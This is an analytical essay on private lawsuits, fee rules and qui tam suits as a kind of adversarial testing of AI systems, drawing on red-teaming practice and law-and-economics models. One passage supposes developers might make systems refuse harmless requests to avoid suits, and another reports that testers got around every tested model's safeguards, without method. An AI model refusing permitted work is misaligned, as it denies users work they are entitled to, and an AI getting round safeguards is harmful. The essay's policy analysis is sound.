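# Private lawsuits as a form of adversarial testing for AI systems

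## How a lawsuit can serve as a test of an AI system

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately trying to make a system fail or cause harm in order to find and fix its faults. AI companies do it to their own models, and governments and outside researchers do it too. A lawsuit over harm from an AI system can also help find and fix faults. A person who thinks a chatbot or a driverless car has injured them gathers evidence of the fault, sets it out in a public document, and asks a court to make the company pay or stop. These people and their lawyers choose their own targets, based on where they expect payment.

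Lawyers call this private enforcement. Burbank, Farhang and Kritzer (2011), in *Private Enforcement of Statutory and Administrative Law in the United States*, use the term for a government's decision to rely on private actors to enforce a law, either instead of public officials or alongside them. According to *Private Enforcement at the Founding and Article II*, private civil suits account for most enforcement in almost every area of American law, including environmental, antitrust, civil rights and securities law.

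### Red teaming and who does it

The term "red teaming" comes from war games. In 1812 the Prussian army adopted a tabletop exercise with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy, and Cold War planners at the RAND Corporation later used red for the Soviet Union. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice from these games to the US National Security Agency, whose red teams tested the security of classified systems in the 1980s. Few people in AI knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Less than a year later, the hacker conference DEF CON hosted the largest AI red-teaming exercise up to that time.

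NIST, the US standards agency, defines *artificial intelligence red-teaming* in its glossary as organised testing that looks for weaknesses in an AI system, often under controlled conditions and with the help of its developers. In *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean*, the Georgetown research centre CSET objects that people use the term for all kinds of AI testing, when red teaming is only one phase of it.

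In the autumn of 2024, the non-profit Humane Intelligence, working with NIST, enrolled 457 US residents to red-team three language models. The participants tried to get a meal planner to give harmful food advice, a travel adviser to make factual errors, and a film and television guide to reveal spoilers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) presents such public exercises as an answer to a common complaint about in-house testing. Most people who can red-team at scale work for AI companies, and critics say company teams focus on the company's own list of harms over those that users would name.

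Companies bring in outsiders to test their AI systems. The interview study *Organization Matters* (2025) includes staff of outsourcing firms whose job is to attack other companies' systems. For Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic presented its own findings alongside those of METR, an independent evaluation group. Other exercises use domain specialists or paid crowdworkers, in groups ranging from under a hundred people to more than a thousand, according to *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026).

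Britain and the United States also run government institutes that test AI systems. By December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested, according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the safeguards were improving, and the time its testers needed to find a general method of defeating a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The American counterpart, CAISI, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. Developers often give it models whose safeguards they have weakened or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

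These institutes depend on developers' permission to test models, and developers can withhold it. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reported in September that Anthropic had declined to let the British institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share new models with the institute before release but later reversed that request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). A plaintiff can sue without the developer's permission, and a court can order the developer to disclose its files.

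### How a US civil suit runs

Before filing a lawsuit, the lawyer and client collect what evidence they can get without the defendant's help, such as messages, medical bills, screenshots, and perhaps the results of their own tests on the product. A chatbot is easier to investigate this way than most industrial products, since anybody with an account can type prompts and save the output.

The plaintiff then files a complaint, which must describe the injury, explain how the defendant caused it, and ask for a remedy. U.S. Courts' *Civil Cases*, the federal judiciary's guide, lists remedies including money, an order to stop the harmful conduct, and a declaration of the parties' rights. Filing is cheap; Burbank and colleagues put the federal fee at $350 in 2011. Anyone can read the complaint and virtually all later filings through PACER, an online records system, unless they are under seal, according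 to U.S. Courts.

Defendants often respond with a motion to dismiss, arguing that the plaintiff would have no legal claim even if every fact in the complaint were true. The federal rules of 1938 asked only for a "short and plain statement of the claim", partly because many injured people could not afford a long investigation before filing. The Supreme Court made this stage harder to survive in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009). A judge now sets aside bare conclusions and asks whether the remaining facts make the claim plausible. This is difficult for someone suing an AI developer, because the facts about training and testing are in the company's files, which the plaintiff gets only at the next stage.

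In the discovery stage of a lawsuit, each side must give the other relevant records, and lawyers can question witnesses under oath. Burbank and colleagues liken its reach to an agency's subpoena power, and they quote the procedure scholar Paul Carrington's remark that "discovery is the American alternative to the administrative state". The side that holds the documents bears most of the cost of document discovery, which gives a company a reason to settle even a weak claim. Critics of American litigation say this happens all the time. Burbank and colleagues read forty years of research as finding disproportionate costs in only a small share of litigation, mainly complex cases with high stakes. A suit against a large AI developer would probably be such a case.

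The parties can settle at any point, even before filing, and "very few cases go all the way to trial" (National Women's Law Center, *Civil Litigation Process*). At trial, the plaintiff has to show that the defendant is more likely than not responsible for the harm, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) says a final judgment can take several years or even decades. By then the developer will usually have replaced the model in dispute.

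### What a plaintiff must prove, and who pays the lawyers

Injury claims mostly fall under tort law, the law of civil wrongs other than breach of contract. Its default standard is negligence, under which the defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care and that failure caused the harm. Under strict liability, the defendant pays for the harm it caused no matter how careful it was. Courts apply strict liability to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in populated areas, and a mixture of the two standards to defective products. Van der Merwe and colleagues think frontier AI could conceivably count as abnormally dangerous, but note that courts are slow to add to the list. The law professor Ryan Calo, interviewed for Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, expects judges to keep applying negligence if they regard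 AI as socially useful.

The liability standard affects what a suit reveals. A plaintiff claiming negligence has to show what the developer did and failed to do in testing, release and monitoring, so its red-team records become evidence.

Other claims rest on a statute, and for these the plaintiff needs a private right of action, a provision that lets private parties sue over a violation. Since the late 1970s, the Supreme Court has been reluctant to find one that Congress did not clearly intend. Some statutes also provide statutory damages, a fixed sum that the defendant owes for each violation without proof of loss. At $1,000 per violation, a defendant would owe $50 million for a fault that affected 50,000 users, even if none of them could prove they lost any money.

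Some of those users might still fail in federal court because they lack standing, which requires a plaintiff to have suffered an injury that a court can recognise. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court objected to the idea that Congress could freely authorise "unharmed plaintiffs" to sue, a passage that *Private Enforcement at the Founding and Article II* takes as a starting point. A researcher who gets a model to produce a dangerous output but is not injured by it will therefore generally have no federal case.

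Under the American Rule, each side pays its own lawyers, win or lose. Many plaintiffs hire lawyers on a contingency fee, under which the lawyer takes a share of any money recovered and gets nothing if the case fails. Fee shifting, which makes the loser pay the winner's legal fees, matters most when a claim would bring in little or no money. Congress has written many fee-shifting provisions to favour plaintiffs who win.

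### The private attorney general

Fee shifting rests on the idea of the "private attorney general", a private person who enforces the law on the public's behalf. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the classic statement of this idea in *Newman v. Piggie Park Enterprises* (1968), a suit over racial discrimination at restaurants in South Carolina. The statute let plaintiffs seek an order to stop the discrimination, but not damages. The Court reasoned that a plaintiff who won such an order did so "not for himself alone but also as a 'private attorney general'", and should ordinarily recover legal fees, because few people could otherwise afford to sue. In *Alyeska* (1975) the Court added that only Congress, not the courts, can authorise fee awards on this ground. Garth, Nagel and Plager, in *The Institution of the Private Attorney General*, found the idea popular with both parties. Liberals hoped it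 would make up for reluctant agencies, and conservatives were glad to privatise law enforcement. Critics see these private enforcers as bounty hunters. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm has brought several suits against AI providers, told Axios that with "complete political gridlock in Washington" firms like Clarkson's can act almost like private attorneys general.

### Suing and red teaming side by side

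Parts of a lawsuit correspond roughly to parts of a red-team exercise. The plaintiff is the tester, the complaint is the bug report, damages are the bounty, and the judgment or settlement is the order to fix the fault.

Red teamers mostly look for faults before anyone is hurt, while plaintiffs usually sue afterwards, because tort law requires an injury and a causal chain leading back to the developer. The victim may not be able to trace that chain. In an example from Van der Merwe and colleagues, a thief uses an AI system to steal a bank login, and the account holder may never learn that AI was involved. One advantage of suing after the harm is that a plaintiff who proves the case has shown that a real person was harmed outside a laboratory, whereas the UK government cautions that its institute's results come from controlled tests and do not assess real-world risk. The threat of a suit can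 also help before release, if it prompts a company to test more.

A red team reports to people who, in principle, want to know what is wrong with the system. Majumdar and colleagues describe the exercise as collaborative and free of blame, and warn against treating it as a contest to collect "gotcha" findings. A legal complaint is closer to such a contest. The plaintiff's lawyer picks the worst outputs and need not mention the test prompts that failed to produce the output the tester was looking for. The defendant's lawyers contest the complaint in turn, and may argue that the user misused the product or that nobody could have foreseen the harm. Some of this hostility is useful, since cross-examination can expose a staged test and few red-team reports face similar scrutiny. But most cases settle before cross-examination.

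Rival law firms also share less than red teamers do, at least while they are still looking for cases. Red teamers sort attacks into shared catalogues such as MITRE ATLAS, which show later teams what others have tried. Law firms compete for clients, and whatever they prepare for a lawsuit is work product, which the other side usually cannot obtain. A competitor can read and copy a filed complaint but will seldom learn which searches found nothing. Once many similar suits are under way, plaintiffs' firms often work together and share what they have found in discovery, but by then they have chosen their target. Several firms may therefore investigate the same fault while overlooking others.

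The amount a plaintiff can win depends on the law and only loosely on how serious the flaw is. Bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, generally pay more for worse flaws, whereas courts award money for injuries that the law recognises. AI-enabled election interference could harm a whole country without giving any individual a claim for damages, while a minor breach of a statute that sets a fixed sum per violation could be worth millions. A company also cannot pay more than it has, so, as van der Merwe and colleagues point out, damages give it no financial reason to guard against harms that would cost more than it is worth.

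Lawsuits perhaps resemble red teaming least in how faults get fixed. Majumdar and colleagues want developers to track each finding, repair the fault and check that the repair has caused no new problem. Without these steps, they argue, red teaming is only a performance. A judge can order a company to stop a practice, but an award of money leaves the company to choose the remedy, and a settlement may change nothing in the product. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil, a law professor, calls the company's freedom to choose a remedy the key advantage of liability. He argues that governments do not know which precautions would make an AI system safe, so the law should make companies responsible for finding out, because they have most of the expertise.

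Whether lawsuits work as a test of AI systems depends on three things. The first is coverage, the share of a system's real harms that a method of oversight finds, weighted by severity. Kennedy and colleagues call a comprehensive view of possible harms the primary objective of red teaming, and plaintiffs who choose cases by how much money they could win could leave large gaps in that view. The second is how far the evidence can be trusted, since each side gathers it in order to win. The third is how developers respond to the threat of being sued. They may repair the product, or they may keep fewer records and have their systems refuse harmless requests, which would make the developers harder to sue but do little for safety.

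## When looking for a violation pays

Someone who might sue over an AI system has to decide whether a possible violation is worth looking for. If money is the aim, the answer depends on the chance p of winning or settling, the award A, and the cost c of searching for the violation and suing over it. The search pays if

p × A > c

The cost, c, includes searches that find nothing. If testing one AI product costs $500 and one product in ten breaks the law, a tester spends $5,000 on average to find a violation. If the suit then costs $3,000, c is $8,000.

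The rule leaves out the harm the violation causes. Harm affects the decision only if the law ties the award to it, and statutory damages are not tied to harm. Suppose a product causes one user $500 of harm and violates a statute that fixes damages at $30,000. If p is 0.6, the expected award is $18,000. After costs of $8,000, the suit nets $10,000 on average, so somebody will file it.

Now suppose a chatbot company wrongly charges five million subscribers $10 each. The total harm is $50 million, 100,000 times as much as in the first case. But if the subscribers cannot bring a class action, in which one suit covers everyone with the same complaint, each must sue separately, and at the same odds each claim is worth $6. The filing fee alone is many times that, so nobody sues.

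The rule also wrongly treats the client and the lawyer as one party. A lawyer working for a third of the award would expect only $6,000 from the first case, less than the $8,000 it costs to bring. That lawyer would turn the case down unless the statute also provided for fee shifting.

### Why a fine might be far larger than the harm

A legislature could have a good reason to set damages of $30,000 for $500 of harm. *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) treats law enforcement as a problem of keeping down the damage that offences do, the expense of catching and convicting offenders, and the burden of punishing them. Fines add almost nothing to that burden because they only transfer money.

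An offender who is indifferent to risk cares only about the expected fine, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. Raising that chance requires more spending on police, judges and juries, while raising the fine costs almost nothing. A government can therefore halve the share of offenders it catches, double the fine, and get the same deterrence for less money. In the simplest version of the model, it should catch very few offenders and impose enormous fines on them. By this reasoning, if one violator in 60 ends up paying, the right penalty for $500 of harm is $30,000, because the expected payment is then $500.

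Becker gives reasons not to go to that extreme. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very high. Some offenders like risk, and the chance of conviction deters them more than the size of the fine does, so catching fewer of them and fining them more would increase crime.

### How a higher fine draws in more enforcers

Becker's trade-off works only if whoever sets the fine also controls how many offenders get caught. In *The Private Enforcement of Law* (working paper 1974, journal article 1975), Landes and Posner asked what happens when private firms catch the offenders. Becker and the economist George Stigler had proposed letting such firms investigate offences, prosecute the offenders and keep the fines. In Landes and Posner's model, many firms compete to do this, and the first to convict an offender keeps the fine. New firms enter until the average cost of a conviction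 equals the fine.

If the legislature then raises the fine, some offenders stop, so there are fewer to catch. But catching each remaining offender pays more, and competition pushes firms to spend up to the new fine on catching one. Total convictions may rise or fall, depending on how many offenders stopped. Either way, each remaining offender is more likely to be caught, because firms spend more per offender.

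An ideal public agency would respond to the higher fine by catching a smaller share of offenders, as Becker recommends. Private enforcers would spend more instead, so Landes and Posner write that a fine set high to save on enforcement "communicates the wrong signal" to them. A legislature that knows this can set a lower fine, but in the model even the best available fine leads to too much enforcement.

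In the $30,000 example, the expected payment equals the $500 harm if one violator in 60 pays. If the chance of collecting the penalty attracts enough law firms that one violator in six pays, the expected payment is $5,000, ten times the harm. A company would then have reason to spend up to $5,000 to avoid $500 of harm, or to drop a useful feature that occasionally breaks the rule.

Landes and Posner limit this argument in two ways. They compare private enforcers with an ideal public agency, and say this does not establish a case for real agencies, which might do worse. They also confine the problem to violations that take effort to detect. The victim of a car crash usually knows who the other driver was, so the penalty doesn't have to be large to make up for offenders who escape. It can equal the harm plus the cost of suing. By that logic, a collision with a driverless car should not attract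 too many enforcers. Over-enforcement is more likely for violations hidden in how a company collected its training data or handled its users' messages.

Legislators cannot foresee every case, so almost any law forbids some conduct that nobody meant to forbid. A public agency can ignore such violations, as in Landes and Posner's example of air traffic controllers who let airlines break excessively strict rules on the spacing of aircraft. Private enforcers would pursue every violation they expected to profit from. If a statute required chatbots to identify themselves as AI in every message, a company that did so only at the start of each conversation would owe the same fixed sum as one that deceived its users all along, and would be easier to catch.

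Paying enforcers for each conviction can also tempt them to increase the supply of offences. They can fabricate an offence, accuse the wrong person, or talk somebody into an offence and then prosecute. They can also learn of a planned crime and wait for it to happen, because the completed crime pays more than the attempt. Landes and Posner expected fabrication and false accusation to be poor investments, since proving a false claim usually costs more than rebutting it, and they thought the entrapment defence would discourage enforcers from inducing offences. An enforcer who waits risks losing the case to a rival. With an AI system, that risk may be small if only one law firm has noticed the fault. The firm also generally has no claim until the fault has injured a client.

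### When private enforcers do too little

In *Private Versus Public Enforcement of Fines* (1979, final version 1980), Polinsky showed that Landes and Posner's result reverses when the harm is large. Private enforcers have to cover their costs out of fines. If an offence is harmful enough, society wants to deter nearly everybody from committing it, which leaves hardly any offenders to fine. Private firms then won't monitor for violations because the fines wouldn't cover the cost.

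Polinsky gives an example in fractions of a person's wealth, converted here to dollars. Suppose everyone has $100,000, and each person's gain from committing the offence is equally likely to be any amount from zero to $100,000. Enforcers must spend $25,000 per person in the population to be able to catch every offender, and half as much to be able to catch half of them. If the fine is an offender's entire wealth, competing private enforcers catch 75% of offenders. The expected fine is then $75,000, which deters three quarters of the population, and the fines collected from the remaining quarter exactly cover the enforcers' costs.

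The private enforcers catch 75% of offenders whether the offence does $70,000 of harm or $10 million. A public agency with the same costs would ideally catch 45% of offenders when the harm is $70,000 and all of them when it is $125,000 or more. Private enforcement is therefore excessive for harms somewhat below $100,000 and inadequate for harms above that. If public enforcement costs more than private, this threshold changes, but Polinsky proves that the public agency is still better for sufficiently large harms.

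One remedy is to separate the enforcer's reward from the offender's fine. Polinsky found that when enforcers compete, a suitable bounty can bring enforcement to the ideal level or arbitrarily close to it. When a single firm does all the enforcing, no bounty fully corrects the shortfall if everyone can be deterred, because the firm loses income from every offender it deters. But if the bounty is smaller than the fine, the offender and the enforcer can both gain by settling privately for an amount in between, and if it is larger, enforcers have a reason to invent offences.

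Polinsky's enforcers do too little because deterrence reduces their income. The overcharged subscribers have plenty of money to recover, but it is split into five million claims. Landes and Posner discuss a similar case, a price-fixing conspiracy in which each buyer loses too little to sue, and describe the class action as a way to transfer all the buyers' claims to one lawyer. If the subscribers could bring a class action, and a court would give their lawyer a quarter of the $50 million if they won, the lawyer's expected fee would be $7.5 million at the same 60% odds. That would pay for a substantial investigation, although Landes and Posner warn that class members may get little or nothing.

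So there can be too many private suits or too few. *The Fundamental Divergence Between the Private and the Social Motive* (Shavell, 1997) traces both errors to what people ignore when they decide whether to sue. They ignore the legal costs they impose on others, which leads to too many suits, and the benefit to others when a suit deters future harm, which leads to too few. Suppose the company spends $15,000 defending the $30,000 case. Together the two sides spend $23,000 on a dispute over $500 of harm, while the damages only move money from one to the other. The suit is still good for society if it makes the company fix a fault that would have done $500 of harm to each of more than 46 other people, but the plaintiff has no financial reason to care whether it does. Shavell's possible corrections include taxing suits in some circumstances and subsidising them in others.

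### If suing became ten times cheaper

AI can draft complaints, and automated tools can send thousands of test prompts to a chatbot. If these tools cut c from $8,000 to $800, some but not all claims would become profitable.

| Claim | p | Expected award | Net if c is $8,000 | Net if c is $800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 in statutory damages | 0.6 | $18,000 | $10,000 | $17,200 |
| $5,000 in statutory damages | 0.6 | $3,000 | −$5,000 | $2,200 |
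| $30,000 in statutory damages, weak case | 0.05 | $1,500 | −$6,500 | $700 |
| $500 loss, no statutory damages | 0.6 | $300 | −$7,700 | −$500 |
| $10 loss, no class action | 0.6 | $6 | −$7,994 | −$794 |

At a 60% chance of success, the smallest award worth pursuing falls from about $13,300 to about $1,300. That could help people with real but modest injuries who cannot find a lawyer today. The subscribers who lost $10 still would not sue, because c would have to fall below $6. Cheaper litigation does little for the harms that private enforcers most neglect. It also makes fixed-sum violations even more attractive to sue over, and over-enforcement is already a danger there.

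It also makes weaker cases worth bringing. With $30,000 at stake, a plaintiff who spends $8,000 needs at least a 27% chance of success, but one who spends $800 needs less than 3%. The company's cost of answering a bad complaint may not fall as far, and the company may settle, which raises p for the next plaintiff with a bad complaint. Landes and Posner predicted something similar if anyone could claim a violation by suing first. People would file "barebones complaints" against large corporations, then wait for someone with investigative skill to buy the claims. American law mostly prevents this by reserving the claim for the victim.

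A tenfold drop in c requires both testing and suing to get cheaper. In the $8,000 example, testing cost $5,000 and the suit cost $3,000. c would fall to $5,300 if only the suit became ten times cheaper, and to $3,500 if only testing did. Neither change alone would make the $5,000 claim worth bringing.

Early signs suggest that AI is making it easier to file lawsuits. *The New Pro Se* (2026) found that the share of federal civil plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 11.3% before generative AI to 16.9% afterwards, and the increase remained after controlling for district, type of case and the pandemic. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil suits in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties, excluding debt collection.

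The share of plaintiffs without lawyers has risen most in suits that require a lot of drafting, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), which compared fiscal 2025 with the average for 2010 to 2022. The share rose by only half a percentage point in intellectual property suits, and by 2.5 points in contract suits. It fell from 6.4% to 4.0% in social security appeals, where capped fees already make lawyers affordable. We would expect this pattern if AI were replacing expensive drafting, but the study notes that the timing alone cannot separate AI from other gradual changes. A rise in self-representation also doesn't show that c has fallen tenfold, or that the new plaintiffs win.

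Developers can also raise c. Ramakrishnan (2026) argues in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the prospect of liability discourages developers from investigating and disclosing poorly understood risks. Plaintiffs then have to find those risks themselves, and cheap drafting doesn't help them learn what happened inside the company.

### When the defendant cannot pay

So far A has been whatever the law awards, but plaintiffs can collect only what the defendant has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines how this changes the behaviour of people and companies that might cause accidents. Someone with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 the same as one of $30,000. An electricity company with assets of $100 million may build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and spend too little on making it safe, because the company stands to lose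 only the $100 million.

The problem is less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose the person with $30,000 can spend $5,000 on a precaution that cuts the chance of a $100,000 accident from 20% to 5%. The precaution prevents $15,000 of expected harm, far more than it costs. Under strict liability, it saves this person only 15% of $30,000, or $4,500, so they don't buy it. Under negligence, a careful person owes nothing, so the precaution removes the whole 20% chance of losing $30,000. That saves them $6,000, and they buy it. This advantage depends on courts knowing what proper care is, which will often be unclear for a new AI system. It also disappears if the defendant has very little to lose. The same precaution would save someone with $20,000 only $4,000 under negligence, which is less than it costs.

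The gap could be much wider for an AI catastrophe. If a developer worth $10 billion has a system with a one in 1,000 chance each year of doing $1 trillion of damage, the expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss is at most $10 million. A safety measure that costs $50 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm but save the developer at most $5 million, so a developer that considered only its liability would not buy it.

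The same limit weakens the plaintiffs' incentive. If the catastrophe injured a million people equally and they shared all the developer's assets, each would get $10,000 for a loss of $1 million. At p = 0.6 and c = $8,000, an individual suit would not be worth filing, though a joint one would. A law firm choosing what to investigate would have no financial reason to prefer a fault that could do $1 trillion of damage to one that could do $10 billion, since either would exhaust the developer's assets. The firm might well ignore both and look for $30,000 violations, which are more common and which the developer can certainly pay for.

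Insurance could raise the limit, but companies that cannot pay for the harm they might cause have less reason to buy it. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 who insures against a $100,000 liability spends 70% of the premium covering losses that would otherwise fall on the victims. Governments can require insurance, or ban companies with too few assets from taking part in a dangerous activity. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, finds that such rules can improve safety but may also keep out some small companies whose activities are worthwhile. Compulsory insurance tends to encourage care if insurers can observe how careful their customers are, and to weaken it if they cannot. An insurer can check fairly easily whether a nuclear plant has installed a safety device, but has more trouble judging how well the company trains its operators.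 An AI developer's insurer would have the same trouble judging how hard the company had looked for dangerous behaviour before release.

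## What qui tam suits show about insiders and government screening

Unlike insurers, the employees who test an AI system know how hard their company looked for dangerous behaviour. But they have little reason to speak up in public, because they could lose their jobs and few of them have an injury of their own to sue over. The False Claims Act, an American law against defrauding the federal government, addresses both obstacles by letting a private person sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of any money recovered. Lawyers call this a qui tam suit, from a Latin phrase for someone who sues for the king as well as for themselves, and they call the person who brings it the relator. The Congressional Research Service's *Qui Tam* (2013) points out that a relator need not have been a victim of the fraud.

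The practice of rewarding informers with a share of the fine is much older than the United States. In 695 King Wihtred of Kent promised half the fine to anyone who informed on a freeman for working on the Sabbath, and by the sixteenth century such rewards were common in English law. They attracted bounty hunters who found forgotten statutes and threatened to sue under them unless the target paid. Some offenders got a friend to sue them first, because the first suit blocked all the others. The jurist Edward Coke classed informers among the "viperous vermin", and in 1566 Elizabeth I issued a proclamation to protect informers from mobs.

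Congress passed the False Claims Act in 1863, after suppliers cheated the Union Army, and strengthened it in 1986 after abuses in defence contracting. Under the modern version, a suit goes through several checks before the defendant has to answer it.

### From the sealed complaint to the payout

Suppose a hospital company bills Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, $10 million for treatments it never gave, and a billing clerk notices. The clerk's lawyer files a complaint under seal, so that only the court and the government know about it, and the court can dismiss the case if the clerk talks about it in public (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021, *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*).

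Some suits fail at once, whether or not their claims are true, because they would tell the government nothing new. Under the first-to-file rule, a second clerk who brings the same claim a week later gets nothing. The rule prevents copycat suits and gives insiders a reason to hurry, though it may shut out someone with better evidence. Another rule bars claims the government is already pursuing, and a third bars suits built from public information unless the relator is what *Qui Tam* calls an "original source". A lawyer who read about the hospital's bills in a newspaper could not sue over them, but the clerk who gave the newspaper the story might be able to.

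The Justice Department investigates the claim together with the agency that lost the money. The law gives them 60 days, but courts grant extensions of six months at a time, and most cases stay under seal for about two years. Investigators interview the clerk and other witnesses and subpoena the hospital's records. An ordinary plaintiff has to survive a motion to dismiss before seeing such records, so a sound suspicion with thin evidence has a better chance in a qui tam suit. A case based on a false suspicion can end before the hospital has spent anything on a public defence. The drawback is that the hospital may go on overbilling while the investigators work.

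The department then decides whether to join the suit. In 2011 it said it joins about 25% of such suits. If it joins, it takes over the case. If it declines, the clerk can continue alone, provided the clerk's lawyer is willing to fund years of litigation for a share of an uncertain award. The lawyer, whose own money is at stake, therefore screens the case a second time.

The department can also end a suit against the relator's wishes, even one it earlier declined to join. It did this in a case over Pfizer's COVID-19 vaccine trial, and a federal appeals court approved the dismissal in November 2026. Willett (2026), in *United States ex rel. Jackson v. Ventavia Research Group, L.L.C.*, wrote for the court that the claims in such suits "remain the Government's to control". The relator, Brook Jackson, had worked for about two weeks at Ventavia, which ran three of the trial's sites, and had repeatedly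 told supervisors that the sites were breaking the trial's rules. Ventavia fired Jackson on the day Jackson took these concerns to the Food and Drug Administration. The government at first let the suit proceed without joining it, but later asked the court to end the case. It argued that the claims had no merit, and also that they conflicted with public-health policy and would burden federal agencies with discovery, two reasons that do not concern whether Jackson was right.

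If the hospital company loses, it owes three times the government's loss, or $30 million, plus a penalty for each false bill. The clerk receives 15% to 25% of the recovery if the department joined the suit ($4.5 million to $7.5 million on the damages alone) and 25% to 30% if it did not ($7.5 million to $9 million). A relator has a reason to look for bigger frauds because they pay more, which is not true for a plaintiff who claims statutory damages.

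That reason would weaken if Congress capped the awards, as the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, once proposed. *Importance of Whistleblowers to Reducing Fraud* (2012), from the pro-whistleblower TAF Coalition, replied that relators would then earn nothing more once the government's losses passed $94 million. The largest cases can take years and cost relators and their lawyers millions, and a cap would discourage them from pursuing a full recovery.

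### A record year, and what the government turned down

Relators filed 1,297 qui tam suits in the fiscal year ending September 2025, up from 980 the year before, according to the Justice Department's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025*. Both figures were records at the time. Qui tam suits accounted for more than $5.3 billion of the year's $6.8 billion in settlements and judgments.

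The government has not collected all of that money and may never. The law firm Covington notes that six cases made up nearly 60% of the $6.8 billion, and that three judgments worth more than $2.8 billion are on appeal. Without those three, the year's total would be about $4 billion.

The appeals matter even more for judging what relators achieve alone. TAF Coalition's *Whistleblowers Had a Record Year in 2025* counts $2.29 billion from suits that the government declined to join, almost double the previous record of $1.2 billion in 2022. But that total includes judgments of $1.6 billion against Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, and $290 million against CVS Caremark, and both companies have appealed. Without those judgments, about $400 million remains. Relators had received only about $330 million from the year's qui tam recoveries, largely because they get no share of an appealed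 judgment until the appeal ends.

If the Janssen judgment survives, the department will have declined to join the suit that produced the largest jury verdict in the Act's history. It might have declined for reasons unrelated to the suit's merit. Engstrom's *Public Regulation of Private Enforcement* (2013) found that the department's choices also depended on its resources, on its need to police cosy settlements between relators and defendants, and on who the defendant was. Engstrom told Stanford Law School that the department was less likely to join suits against Fortune 100 companies or leading defence contractors, and that judges should therefore be wary of treating its decision as a judgment of a case's merit. His statistics did not support the stronger versions of some critics' claim that the suits the department joins do well only because defendants fear the government.

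Political priorities also shape the government's screening. In May 2025 the department announced that it would use the Act against recipients of federal money whose diversity programmes, in its view, break civil rights law. A different administration would probably have screened for something else. IBM paid about $17 million in April 2026 to settle the first major case, while denying liability, according to Morrison Foerster's *True Facts About False Claims* (2026).

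The rise in filings may have little to do with insiders. Nearly two thirds of the new suits concerned neither health care nor defence, according to Covington. TAF Coalition reports that the department appears to credit the growth to "data miners", who use AI to search public data for signs of fraud, and that it has invited more such suits. The law bars suits built from public information, so data miners have to argue that their analysis adds something the public record did not already disclose. Most suits stay sealed for about two years, so it is too early to know how often the data miners are right.

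Nobody can say what share of all fraud these suits catch, because the amount of undetected fraud is unknown. TAF Coalition divides the $5.34 billion by federal spending of about $7 trillion and gets 0.076%, but this is a share of spending rather than of fraud. Measuring the coverage of lawsuits over AI would present the same difficulty.

### Whether rewards bring out better information

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, tried to find out who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started from 2,171 shareholder class actions and excluded foreign companies, companies with less than $750 million in assets, suits that courts had dismissed or that had settled for less than $3 million, and some other doubtful cases. For each remaining case, they read about 800 news articles to identify who had set off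 the scandal. They credited the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal with exposing Enron, though most accounts would name the executive Sherron Watkins.

Employees exposed 17% of the frauds, auditors 10%, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7%, and private law firms 3%. Dyck and colleagues attribute the gap to the effort of searching. An employee often learns of a fraud through ordinary work, while an outside lawyer has to look for it, so the employee's search cost in the payoff rule is close to zero.

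The study's best evidence on rewards comes from comparing industries. Qui tam suits are more often possible in health care, because the government pays for so much of it. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in all other industries. The gap remained when Dyck and colleagues controlled for other differences between industries. Successful relators in their sample collected $46.7 million on average.

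Still, health care may have other features that make employees more likely to speak up. The sample also contains only frauds that somebody exposed, so it cannot show how many stay hidden where there is no reward. And because the companies settled before any verdict, some of the "frauds" may have been gross negligence or honest mistakes.

Dey and colleagues got closer to cause and effect by looking at what happened when the rewards changed. Their data cover 5,138 qui tam suits filed between 1994 and 2012. In that period appeals courts in three regions made decisions that, on Dey and colleagues' reading, raised what relators could expect to earn. The study compared trial courts in those regions with trial courts elsewhere, before and after each decision. Where the rewards rose:

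- relators filed 6.9% more suits;
- the department investigated the average suit for 36.5% longer;
- the share of suits that the department joined rose by 3.2%, and the share that settled rose by 3%.

Critics' main complaint about paying informers is that rewards attract employees who have a grudge or have misunderstood what they saw, and whose suits waste the time of companies and regulators. Fewer than 30% of the suits in the sample ended in a settlement, which Dey and colleagues take to suggest that most lacked merit or strong enough evidence. But if higher rewards mainly brought in bad suits, the share that settled should have fallen as rewards rose, and instead it went up slightly. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2007), an earlier version of the other study, likewise reported that rewards helped to expose fraud without adding frivolous suits.

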